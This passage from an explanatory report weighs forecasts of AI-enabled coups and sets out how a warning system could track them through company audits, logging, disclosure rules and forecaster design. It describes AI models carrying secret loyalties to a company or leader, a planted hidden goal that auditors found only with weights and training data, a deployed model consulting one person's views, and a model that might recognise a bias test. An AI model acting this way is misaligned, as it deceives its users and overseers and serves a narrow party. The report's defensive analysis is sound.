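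Filan suggested that a chief executive would also be afraid of the AI, because one that can hide its loyalty to the boss could equally hide goals of its own. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a one in 20 chance of handing the world to it. Davidson answered that being able to deceive doesn't mean wanting to, and that engineers can teach a model to pass particular tests without making it able to pass tests it has never seen. But he accepted that plotters would want to get their AI into the army faster than their competitors did, and that a company worried about losing control of it would hesitate.

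A president doesn't face these obstacles, since there is no secret for anyone to discover. Alexander also finds a government seizure of power scarier, although he expects Americans would have many chances to notice and stop it. Davidson sees arguments on both sides about whether a president or a company is the greater threat, but he thinks leaders of already autocratic states, such as China and Russia, could most easily use loyal AI to make their rule permanent.

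Some remedies would shift the risk from one group to another. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of auditing AI models for secret loyalties. Audits could stop a company from seizing power, but they would also prevent a well-meaning company from keeping a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them.

### A panel's forecast for 2040

The largest group to forecast anything close to these scenarios is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include over 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Not all of them answer every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

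The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the ninth round of its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are in that class now, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to be about the same in 2040.

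The panel then assumed rapid AI progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that the total would reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. The Institute describes a total of four as two of today's eight largest democracies turning authoritarian. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

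The two results measure different things, so they don't show a jump from almost no risk to 25%. "About the same number" is a middle estimate, while the 25% is the chance of an unlikely extreme. Someone could think that two is the most likely total in both cases and still give a 25% chance of four or more. To see how much difference rapid progress makes, a reader would also need the chance of four or more without that assumption, which the Institute's summary doesn't include.

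Even that comparison would hide some of the effect, because a forecast without the assumption already allows for rapid progress. If $w$ is the chance of rapid progress, and the chance of four or more is $P_R$ with rapid progress and $P_N$ without it, the overall chance is

$$P = w\,P_R + (1-w)\,P_N$$

Suppose $w$ is 20%, $P_R$ is 25% and $P_N$ is 5%. The overall chance is then 9%, even though rapid progress makes the risk five times as high. An unconditional forecast of little change could therefore mean that the experts thought rapid progress unlikely. Comparing forecasts for rapid and slow progress would be clearer. The Institute published such a comparison for a different danger, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put its chance by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow.

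Even a clean comparison wouldn't show that AI caused the difference. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, and AI has no effect on democracy in either. In the first, governments are already escaping their legal limits and push AI hard, so that the chance of rapid progress is 60% and the chance of two democracies falling is 30%. In the second, the figures are 20% and 5%. A forecaster who learns that progress is rapid should then think the first future three times as likely as the second, and should give a 24% chance that two democracies fall, compared with 13% if progress is not rapid. The forecasts differ even though AI has no effect. The Institute is careful about this and says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk.

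The panel's reasons suggest that it does expect AI to have an effect, but mostly through means other than coups. Experts who gave higher totals wrote that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression, and widens the range of possible political outcomes. The first three are tools for backsliding, which the question counts together with coups.

The two probabilities imply a rough risk for each country. If all eight democracies had the same independent risk of about 12% by 2040, or a little under 1% a year, there would be a 25% chance that at least two fall and a 6% chance that at least three do, close to the panel's 5%. There would also be a 64% chance that at least one falls. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's expectation of little change overall, unless its members think rapid progress is unlikely or expect democracies to fall together. The medians of separate answers also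 need not be consistent with one another.

The question should at least be easy to settle, because the Economist Intelligence Unit publishes its classification and anyone can look up the largest economies. But the total could also rise because an authoritarian country's economy grew into the top ten. The index classes a country as authoritarian only if it scores 4 or less out of 10, so a self-coup that left the United States with a score of 5 would not count towards the panel's total. Metaculus users expected the United States to score 7.08 in 2040, with a range of 6.26 to 7.68. In October 2025, the site listed that forecast, made by 55 people, beside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021).

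### Individuals and small crowds

Davidson has given the only direct estimate of the danger he and his colleagues describe. In *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was 10% "or something". Ignoring AI, he would have said perhaps 2%, based on existing political trends. He found the risk over five years much harder to judge and gave no figure, but said he couldn't rule out AI research becoming automated within three years and a takeover two years after that.

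This is one person's rough guess, and Davidson works on the problem full time because he thinks it is serious. But his two figures separate AI's contribution more clearly than the panel's do, because he compares the same country and period with and without AI.

Alexander's number is harder to use as an estimate of coup risk. If AI doesn't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that the transition permanently curtails human potential in some other way. That includes AI serving a regime with abhorrent values, AI with partly wrong goals of its own, an engineered plague and nuclear war. He also thinks most successful AI-enabled coups would turn out fine, because a dictator with total security and limitless wealth would have little reason to be cruel. Those coups may not count towards his 30%, so his estimate of the chance of a coup could be higher or lower.

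Forecasting sites have a few related questions. Metaculus has will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Manifold, which uses play money, has *Will the US Government lose its monopoly on violence within its borders* and *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* The table gives their forecasts alongside the others.

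| Question | Who answered, and when | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more authoritarian states among the ten largest economies in 2040, if AI progress is rapid | LEAP's experts, May–June 2026 | About 25% |
| AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | Davidson, 2025 | About 10% |
| AI company a military power five years after AGI | 59 Metaculus users, November 2025 | 6% |
| "How much democracy" there will be five years after AGI | 36 Metaculus users, October 2025 | 13.2% |
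| US government loses its monopoly on violence before 2035 | 77 Manifold traders, October 2025 | 10% |
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030 | A handful of Manifold traders, March 2025 | 34% |
| Human potential permanently curtailed, if AI doesn't eliminate humanity | Alexander, June 2026 | 30% |

The 13.2% is far below another Metaculus forecast, by 29 people, that 52.5% of the world's population will live in a democracy in 2040, but the two questions may define democracy differently. If the question about AGI counts only liberal democracies, where a small minority of people live now, 13.2% would mean little change. Metaculus users also gave a 6% chance that one AI company will dominate the world economy five years after AGI, and a 20% chance that the US government will take control of an AI company or project before 2029. Davidson and colleagues would take the last forecast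 seriously, because they advise governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless it's necessary to reduce other risks.

Other polls hardly count as forecasts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026) reports that the experts' main worries included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. But according to the Council's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the survey asked experts to score how concentrated AI capabilities would be by 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100, not to give a probability. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asked 37 AI models how likely it is that someone will misuse advanced AI to create an authoritarian government that nobody could remove. Sixteen chose 20% to 33%, and 13 chose something higher. The question had no deadline, nobody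 will score the answers, and the answers aren't independent because the models were trained on much the same text.

### Questions that could resolve the wrong way

No forecasting site seems to have asked directly whether someone will carry out an AI-enabled coup. The closest questions could easily resolve Yes even if no such coup happened, or No even if one did.

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the "administrative disempowerment" question for a study of which events AI experts would find most informative about catastrophic risk. It resolves Yes if credible reports show that AI systems did any one of five things. They would have to:

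- cut off at least 1% of a country's people from a significant part of their money for a year, or domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP;
- stop at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a liberal democracy's national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months;
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months;
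- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year.

These thresholds are precise, but a law that used AI age checks to keep children off social media might meet the internet threshold, since children are more than a tenth of the population in most countries. A president who used AI to plan a self-coup and then ruled through ordinary police might meet none of them. One commenter on Manifold objected that most people would take the phrase to mean something closer to AI taking over a national government.

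The question about the monopoly on violence relies more on its author's judgement. The author would probably resolve it Yes if a technology company had its own drone army and the government couldn't do much about it short of using nuclear weapons, which covers one of the company scenarios. But a president who used robot soldiers to cancel elections would still have a monopoly on violence, so the question would probably resolve No. The long wait for a payout may also have inflated the 10%. One trader who put the chance at no more than 3% still thought a price of about 6% was justified because the question doesn't settle until 2035.

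Davidson's estimate has no resolution criteria, and writing them would be difficult. If a president seizes power in 2035 with help from AI planning and surveillance, someone has to decide whether the president could have done it without them. A successful plotter would also have no reason to reveal that an AI system was secretly loyal to them. The panel's question avoids these problems by ignoring causes, so it can't show whether AI was responsible.

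### How the forecasts do as warnings

Nobody can check the calibration of these numbers yet, because none of the outcomes is known. For American political scientists, Little could measure pessimism against past events, but there are no past events for checking the estimates of specialists in AI-enabled coups, so nobody knows whether to lower those estimates or raise them.

The forecasts also do little to distinguish between countries. Most concern the United States or the world, and the panel's 25% doesn't specify which two democracies would fall. The 2026 pilot index in *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* does compare countries, with scores from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. Its top ten are all liberal democracies. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers varied the weights and the way they filled in missing data, but it did change when they multiplied indicators instead of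 adding them, which penalises a country more for a single severe weakness. That could matter a great deal for AI-enabled coups, because a country with good courts and a free press may also be home to the company with the strongest AI. The index also doesn't measure how much more likely backsliding is in one country than in another.

Most of these questions look ten or more years ahead, but that doesn't mean they give ten years' warning. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that the danger will probably emerge and be settled within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. His 10% over 30 years averages about 0.35% a year. If the eight percentage points he attributes to AI all fell within four years, the risk would be about 2% a year in that period and close to his estimate without AI the rest of the time. To give warning, the forecast would have to rise as that period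 began. The Metaculus questions about the world five years after AGI can't show this, because the danger may have passed or the coup may have happened by the time they resolve.

Davidson and colleagues specify who might seize power and how but give no probability for each route, while the forecasters gave probabilities but said very little about the route. Legislators who learned that the chance of a company becoming a military power had risen from 6% to 12% would not know which company to investigate or what to look for in its contracts with the army.

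## What carries over to AI, and how a warning system could be built

A warning system could give those legislators something to look for if its questions covered steps towards a seizure of power, such as a company shutting out its auditors, as well as the seizure itself. No forecasting group seems to run such a system for AI-enabled coups. Its designers would have to infer how it should work from the record on ordinary coups and democratic backsliding. Part of that record may not apply, because it comes from plots that needed many people and from events with plenty of precedents.

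### Starting without a base rate

A forecaster who knows nothing about a country can start from the average for all countries, which is a coup attempt in just under 4% of country-years since 1950. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the quiet years are weak evidence of safety, because in nearly all of them no AI system could have replaced a plotter's helpers. An old rule for events that have never happened puts the chance for next year, after $n$ years without one, at

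$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Counting from 1950 gives an estimate of about 1.3%, while counting only 2025 and 2026 gives 25%. The estimate depends almost entirely on when AI became capable enough to matter, if it has.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers also disagree about the structure of scenarios for catastrophic AI risks, as well as the values of the key parameters. The paper adds that existing analyses are hard to use for setting risk thresholds.

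Some of the old base rates should still apply, though. A president who used AI to escape legal limits would probably do much that elected leaders have done before, such as weakening courts and prosecuting opponents. Davidson told Filan that military coups in mature democracies are very rare, but that executive coups are not "off the cards" even without AI. Statistical models can already detect some of the trouble that precedes executive coups. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a model based on news coverage, trained on the years 1989 to 2014 and tested on the period up to October 2025. It could tell higher-risk months from lower-risk ones for several kinds of institutional disruption. It would presumably still work if a leader used software instead of human censors, as long as newspapers could report what was happening.

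A forecaster could presumably start from the ordinary rate of democratic backsliding under sitting leaders and raise it as the government automates. A takeover by a company has no comparable starting point, so a probability for it is little more than a guess.

### Fewer people who might talk

Some coups have needed very few soldiers. Forethought cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup. Such small groups could win because everyone else stood aside, and plotters often had to reveal themselves to get others to do so. In one tactic Davidson described to Filan, the plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone present supports the coup, and nobody objects.

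Suppose that each person who knows of a plot has an independent chance $s$ of giving it away. If $n$ people know, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With $s$ at 2%, a plot known to 100 people leaks 87% of the time, one known to ten people 18% of the time, and one known to three people 6% of the time. If AI cuts the number of helpers from 100 to three, it removes most of the warning that leaks could give.

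People outside a plot could also expose it, however. Forethought accepts that building a private army today is slow and virtually impossible to hide. Its scenario of a secret build-up depends on AI systems that can design and manufacture weapons without people. Until such systems exist, a plotter would need suppliers, builders and power companies, some of which might notice orders that made no commercial sense. Engineers, auditors and procurement officials would see other parts of the plot. If 200 such people each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting what they saw, the chance of at least one report would be 63%.

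That figure is probably too optimistic, because employees of one company share a boss, a legal department and a fear of losing their jobs, so if one stays silent the others may too. Fragments of evidence are also ambiguous. An engineer who notices that nobody reviewed a change to a training run can't easily tell whether the reason is a plot or a tight deadline. A warning system would be most useful for putting such fragments together.

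Plotters have also depended on other people to run the country after seizing power. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. He expects that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. But *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. For example, competition could give ordinary customers access to ever better models, and companies that had fallen behind could catch up.

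### Signs inside companies

Researchers who study ordinary coups look at whether a government can pay its soldiers. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* treats government revenue, military spending and the status of any IMF programme as leading signals. Masunda (2025) built an early-warning model for African Union states from indicators that include constitutional crises and economic grievances. According to the article, the model could have warned of Guinea's 2021 coup months ahead, but testing a model on a past coup is much easier than forecasting one.

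Unpaid wages would not turn a robot against the government or stop it from obeying an illegal order. If a company's leaders were the plotters, the useful signs would be who can use its strongest model, who checks changes to the next one, and whether outsiders may test either model. The public often learns such things late. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months.

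A hidden loyalty would be even harder to detect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes loyalties that a company documents, which public scrutiny might restrain, from concealed ones, which need technical tests. Those tests depend on how much access the testers have. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors found it only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and a team that could only question the model failed.

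Outsiders can sometimes notice suspicious behavior in a model. The conference paper also reports that a deployed frontier model was found to systematically consult one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 forum post, argues that three conditions must hold at once before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe, the first being the ability to train the model to be loyal.

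An AI plot might leave better evidence than a human one, since two colonels can agree on a coup during a walk and leave no record. Forethought recommends that companies log how staff use their internal models, though the logs help only if the chief executive can't switch them off. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model's weights straight after training and storing copies in several safe places, so that anyone checking later could detect tampering.

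### Questions about steps

A question such as "Will there be an AI-enabled coup by 2040?" attracts little effort, provides no feedback for years and may be impossible to settle. Forecasters have done better on questions about recognisable events in the near future. This suggests that a warning system should use many short-term questions about steps that would make a seizure of power easier, settled every few months.

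McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. They then measured how much the answer to each question would shift forecasts of extinction. On average, their questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, though this rests on the judgement of eight superforecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) published the extinction question together with the four most informative nearer-term ones.

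The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $q$ be the chance that the nearer event happens, $a$ the chance of the distant outcome if it does, and $b$ the chance if it doesn't. The average size of the change in the distant forecast is

$$2q(1-q)\,|a-b|$$

Robots surrounding a parliament would be very strong evidence of a coup, but the warning would come too late. Asking about it would also shift the forecast by only 0.9 percentage points on average if $q$ is 1%, $a$ is 50% and $b$ is 4%. A company ending outside tests of its models is much weaker evidence, but asking about it would shift the forecast by 4.2 points on average if $q$ is 20%, $a$ is 15% and $b$ is 2%. All these probabilities are invented.

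The table shows how published indicators could become questions. Some of the indicators come from Delaney and colleagues, Forethought, and Dillingham and colleagues. Others come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The wording of the questions is illustrative.

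| Indicator | Example question, to settle by 1 July 2027 | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the strongest internal systems | Will company A publicly confirm that it logs every use of its strongest internal model, including use by executives? | No |
| Human checks on AI development | Will company B report that human experts reviewed under half of the changes to its training process last quarter? | Yes |
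| Rules on AI in the armed forces | Will the defence ministry publish a rule that autonomous weapons need orders from more than one official? | No |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Will an auditor with access to weights and training data publish findings on a model that the government uses? | No |
| Reporting duties | Will any leading developer start reporting on the risks of internal use less often than every three months? | Yes |
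| Company scorecards | Will company C's governance grade fall in the next AI Safety Index? | Yes |

A worrying answer to any one of these questions usually has an innocent explanation, but several in a row about the same company or government would be a reason to look more closely.

It can also be unclear whether a change in an indicator is good or bad. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people can use internal models, including versions with weaker safety filters, because each of those people could misuse them. Forethought worries about the opposite case, in which only a few executives have access. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reports that access already ranges from the whole company to select teams or executives. One reader would see a fall from 500 users to five as good security, while another would see it as a step towards a coup. It is therefore better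 to ask whether anyone can use the model without being observed.

Scorecards don't need a company's cooperation, and their results change over time. Between editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also flagged the industry's turn towards military uses of AI as an emerging harm. But the grades are expert ratings, so a lower grade could mean that the graders have become stricter.

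Short questions also make calibration testable. A group that answers 30 questions a quarter has 120 results after a year. If it says 10% every time and the questions are unrelated, about 12 of the events should happen. If only four do, its forecasts are almost certainly too high, because so few would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. A good score on the steps would not prove that the group understands how they lead to a coup. The only support for that is still argument.

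### Wording, forecasters and misses

Testing the criteria before launch could catch errors like the one that led Metaculus to annul its question on mergers. Organisers could give each draft question to several people and AI systems, along with a list of past events, and ask which events would count. They would rewrite any question that drew different answers. This test would also show whether the event had already happened. Organisers could also name a small panel in advance to rule on cases that no wording can settle.

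The questions should also cover failed attempts, such as the federal lawsuit in Alaska that the Democracy Threat Index missed. For example, forecasters should be asked both whether a president will gain personal command of autonomous weapons and whether the president will ask for it.

Several groups should forecast separately, for example specialists in AI companies, specialists in backsliding, a general crowd, and AI systems from different makers. Averaging helps only to the extent that the groups make different mistakes. If $n$ groups are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the squared error of their average, compared with that of one group, is

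$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Averaging four groups' forecasts cuts the squared error by 60% when the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.8. Groups that can see each other's forecasts tend to converge, which raises $\rho$, so each should submit its forecast before the organisers publish any.

The organisers should then look at the disagreements before averaging anything. For Nancy Lacore's candidacy, an average would have hidden that two AI systems had found her filing. This suggests that when there is a large gap, someone should ask the outlying group for its evidence.

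A record of misses should list false alarms, events that came without warning, and events that no question covered, like martial law in South Korea. Warnings that led somebody to act need a separate list, because a simple score would count a warning as a false alarm if an audit stopped the plot. Organisers could state beforehand what would show the danger was real, such as a court judgment or a regulator's finding. In South Korea, the High Court's finding on Yoon's drone flights came more than two years after Kim Min-seok's accusation, so organisers would have to keep the list open for years.

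That requires steady funding and a sponsor that stays committed, which CoupCast's did not.

### When a weak alarm is enough

Most alarms from such a system would be false. That would not make them useless, because the right response depends on what it costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real, $C$ the cost of the response and $L$ the loss it would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average if

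$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%. An alarm that is right one time in twenty is well above it, since twenty responses would cost 20 and prevent one loss of 50. The coup model that Beger and Ward tested raised about 20 false alarms for each attempt it caught, so even a system no better than that could justify a response whose cost is small relative to the loss.

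Few responses are certain to work. If this one stops only two in five seizures of power, the threshold becomes $1/(0.4 \times 50)$, or 5%, and the same alarm only just justifies the response.

The missing base rate matters here. Suppose that the danger is real in 0.5% of cases, and that the alarm goes off in half of those and in 5% of the others. Then

$$p = \frac{0.005 \times 0.5}{0.005 \times 0.5 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 4.8\%$$

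That is again about one in twenty. If the danger is real in only 0.05% of cases, the same alarm is right about one time in 200, and a response costing 1 is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. This suggests starting with responses that cost so little that the uncertainty hardly matters, and taking costlier steps only as evidence builds up. The costs in this table are invented, and the loss is again 50.

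| Response | Cost | Worthwhile if the danger is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the company | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| An outside audit with access to weights and training data | 1 | 2% |
| Suspending a military contract | 10 | 20% |

Evidence from ordinary coups can help estimate the loss. The Barcelona researchers found that GDP per head falls by roughly 10% to 14% (10 to 15 log points) within a decade of a coup. In a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, a 10% loss is $100 billion a year. Avoiding a single year of that loss would justify a $10 million audit if the audit had more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a coup.

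GDP could be a poor measure of the harm from an AI-enabled coup, though. The economy might grow rapidly under a dictator with a huge AI workforce, and most of the harm would be a possibly permanent loss of political freedom.

The rule becomes dangerous if people treat the loss as practically infinite, because it would then justify any response at any probability. That would include seizing an AI company on a 2% suspicion, which might itself be the power grab. Some responses therefore need far better evidence than the rule requires, especially those that give one official more control. Audits, hearings and disclosure are safer because they spread information to more people. Forethought also thinks that many would-be plotters are opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if they found themselves able to do it easily. If so, small early measures could prevent more attempts than their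 size suggests.

A response can also make matters worse by prompting a plotter to hurry. If it adds one percentage point to the risk and the loss is 50, the expected loss rises by 0.5, and the threshold for the audit rises from 2% to 3%.

### What could defeat it

An employee with evidence of a plot may have no safe way to use it. Betting on it could lead to prosecution, and explaining a forecast in public could break a confidentiality agreement. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. It also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks the systems for help with a coup. Without a protected channel, forecasters would see only what companies and governments chose to publish.

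By inference, reports sent through such a channel should reach at least two bodies, one of them outside the executive. Forethought suggests that companies share information with legislators from all major parties, and these legislators could be among the recipients. The recipients could tell forecasters only whether a report had led to a formal inquiry, because publishing the number of reports would encourage people to inflate it.

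Companies also control many of the facts needed to settle forecasting questions. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to report on them, by default every three months. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for these plans. Delaney and colleagues also want most data on insider threats to go to regulators in confidence, since the details could help a malicious employee. Charnock and colleagues would keep public disclosures to broad summaries where details might help competitors. Both positions are reasonable, but they mean that forecasters would be predicting a company's public statements about itself.

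Regulators could partly solve this by publishing only whether a confidential figure had crossed a stated line. A question's rules could also count a missing report as the worrying answer, so that companies gained nothing by withholding one. A company can still meet a threshold while defeating its purpose, for instance by having tired engineers click through just over half of the changes that need review. Checking for this takes outsiders with real access. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

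Government auditors also have a conflict of interest. Dillingham and colleagues note that every US institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. They have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but little reason to check for loyalty to the president. The labs depend on the executive for contracts, and in 2025 four of them signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each. Dillingham and colleagues propose an evaluator that answers to Congress.

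The AI systems that would do much of the forecasting may come from the companies being monitored. AI forecasters are usually built on models such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten, so two forecasting firms may share one underlying model. On that blog, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters and a human one about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. The AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and the human gave 5% to 10%. That agreement is encouraging on a question about colds, but a model with a hidden loyalty could be accurate about everything except its own maker, and its good record would make its reassurances about that company more convincing.

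Alexander expects prediction markets to correct biased AI systems, because the better forecaster takes the other's money. That works for questions that settle often, but it would do little about a bias that appears only on a rare question about one company. Organisers could instead compare how models from different makers forecast the same event, and ask each model the same question with the company names swapped. If a model gave lower risk estimates whenever the question was about its own maker, that would be a reason to suspect bias. This idea is untested, and a capable model might recognise the test, so at least one group of human forecasters should work without AI help.

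Accusations of partisanship would be hard to avoid, since a warning about a president is bad news for the president's party. Bright Line Watch has faced such complaints over its choice of questions. Alexander thinks AI forecasters may partly escape charges of bias, but people would still choose the questions. Concern about executive overreach isn't confined to one party. Dillingham and colleagues illustrate executive pressure on technology companies with the Biden administration's efforts to make social media platforms remove posts. Organisers could invite both parties to propose questions, word the questions around offices rather than people, and test each one against earlier administrations before launch.

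A published list of indicators would also teach plotters what to avoid, and 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people might conceal what they were doing or remove safeguards that got in their way. It would help to ask forecasters whether safeguards will be removed, because a company or president would then trigger a warning by ending audits. Dillingham and colleagues similarly argue that once it is normal for labs to take part in independent testing, a decision to shut testers out is more visible and provokes a stronger reaction.
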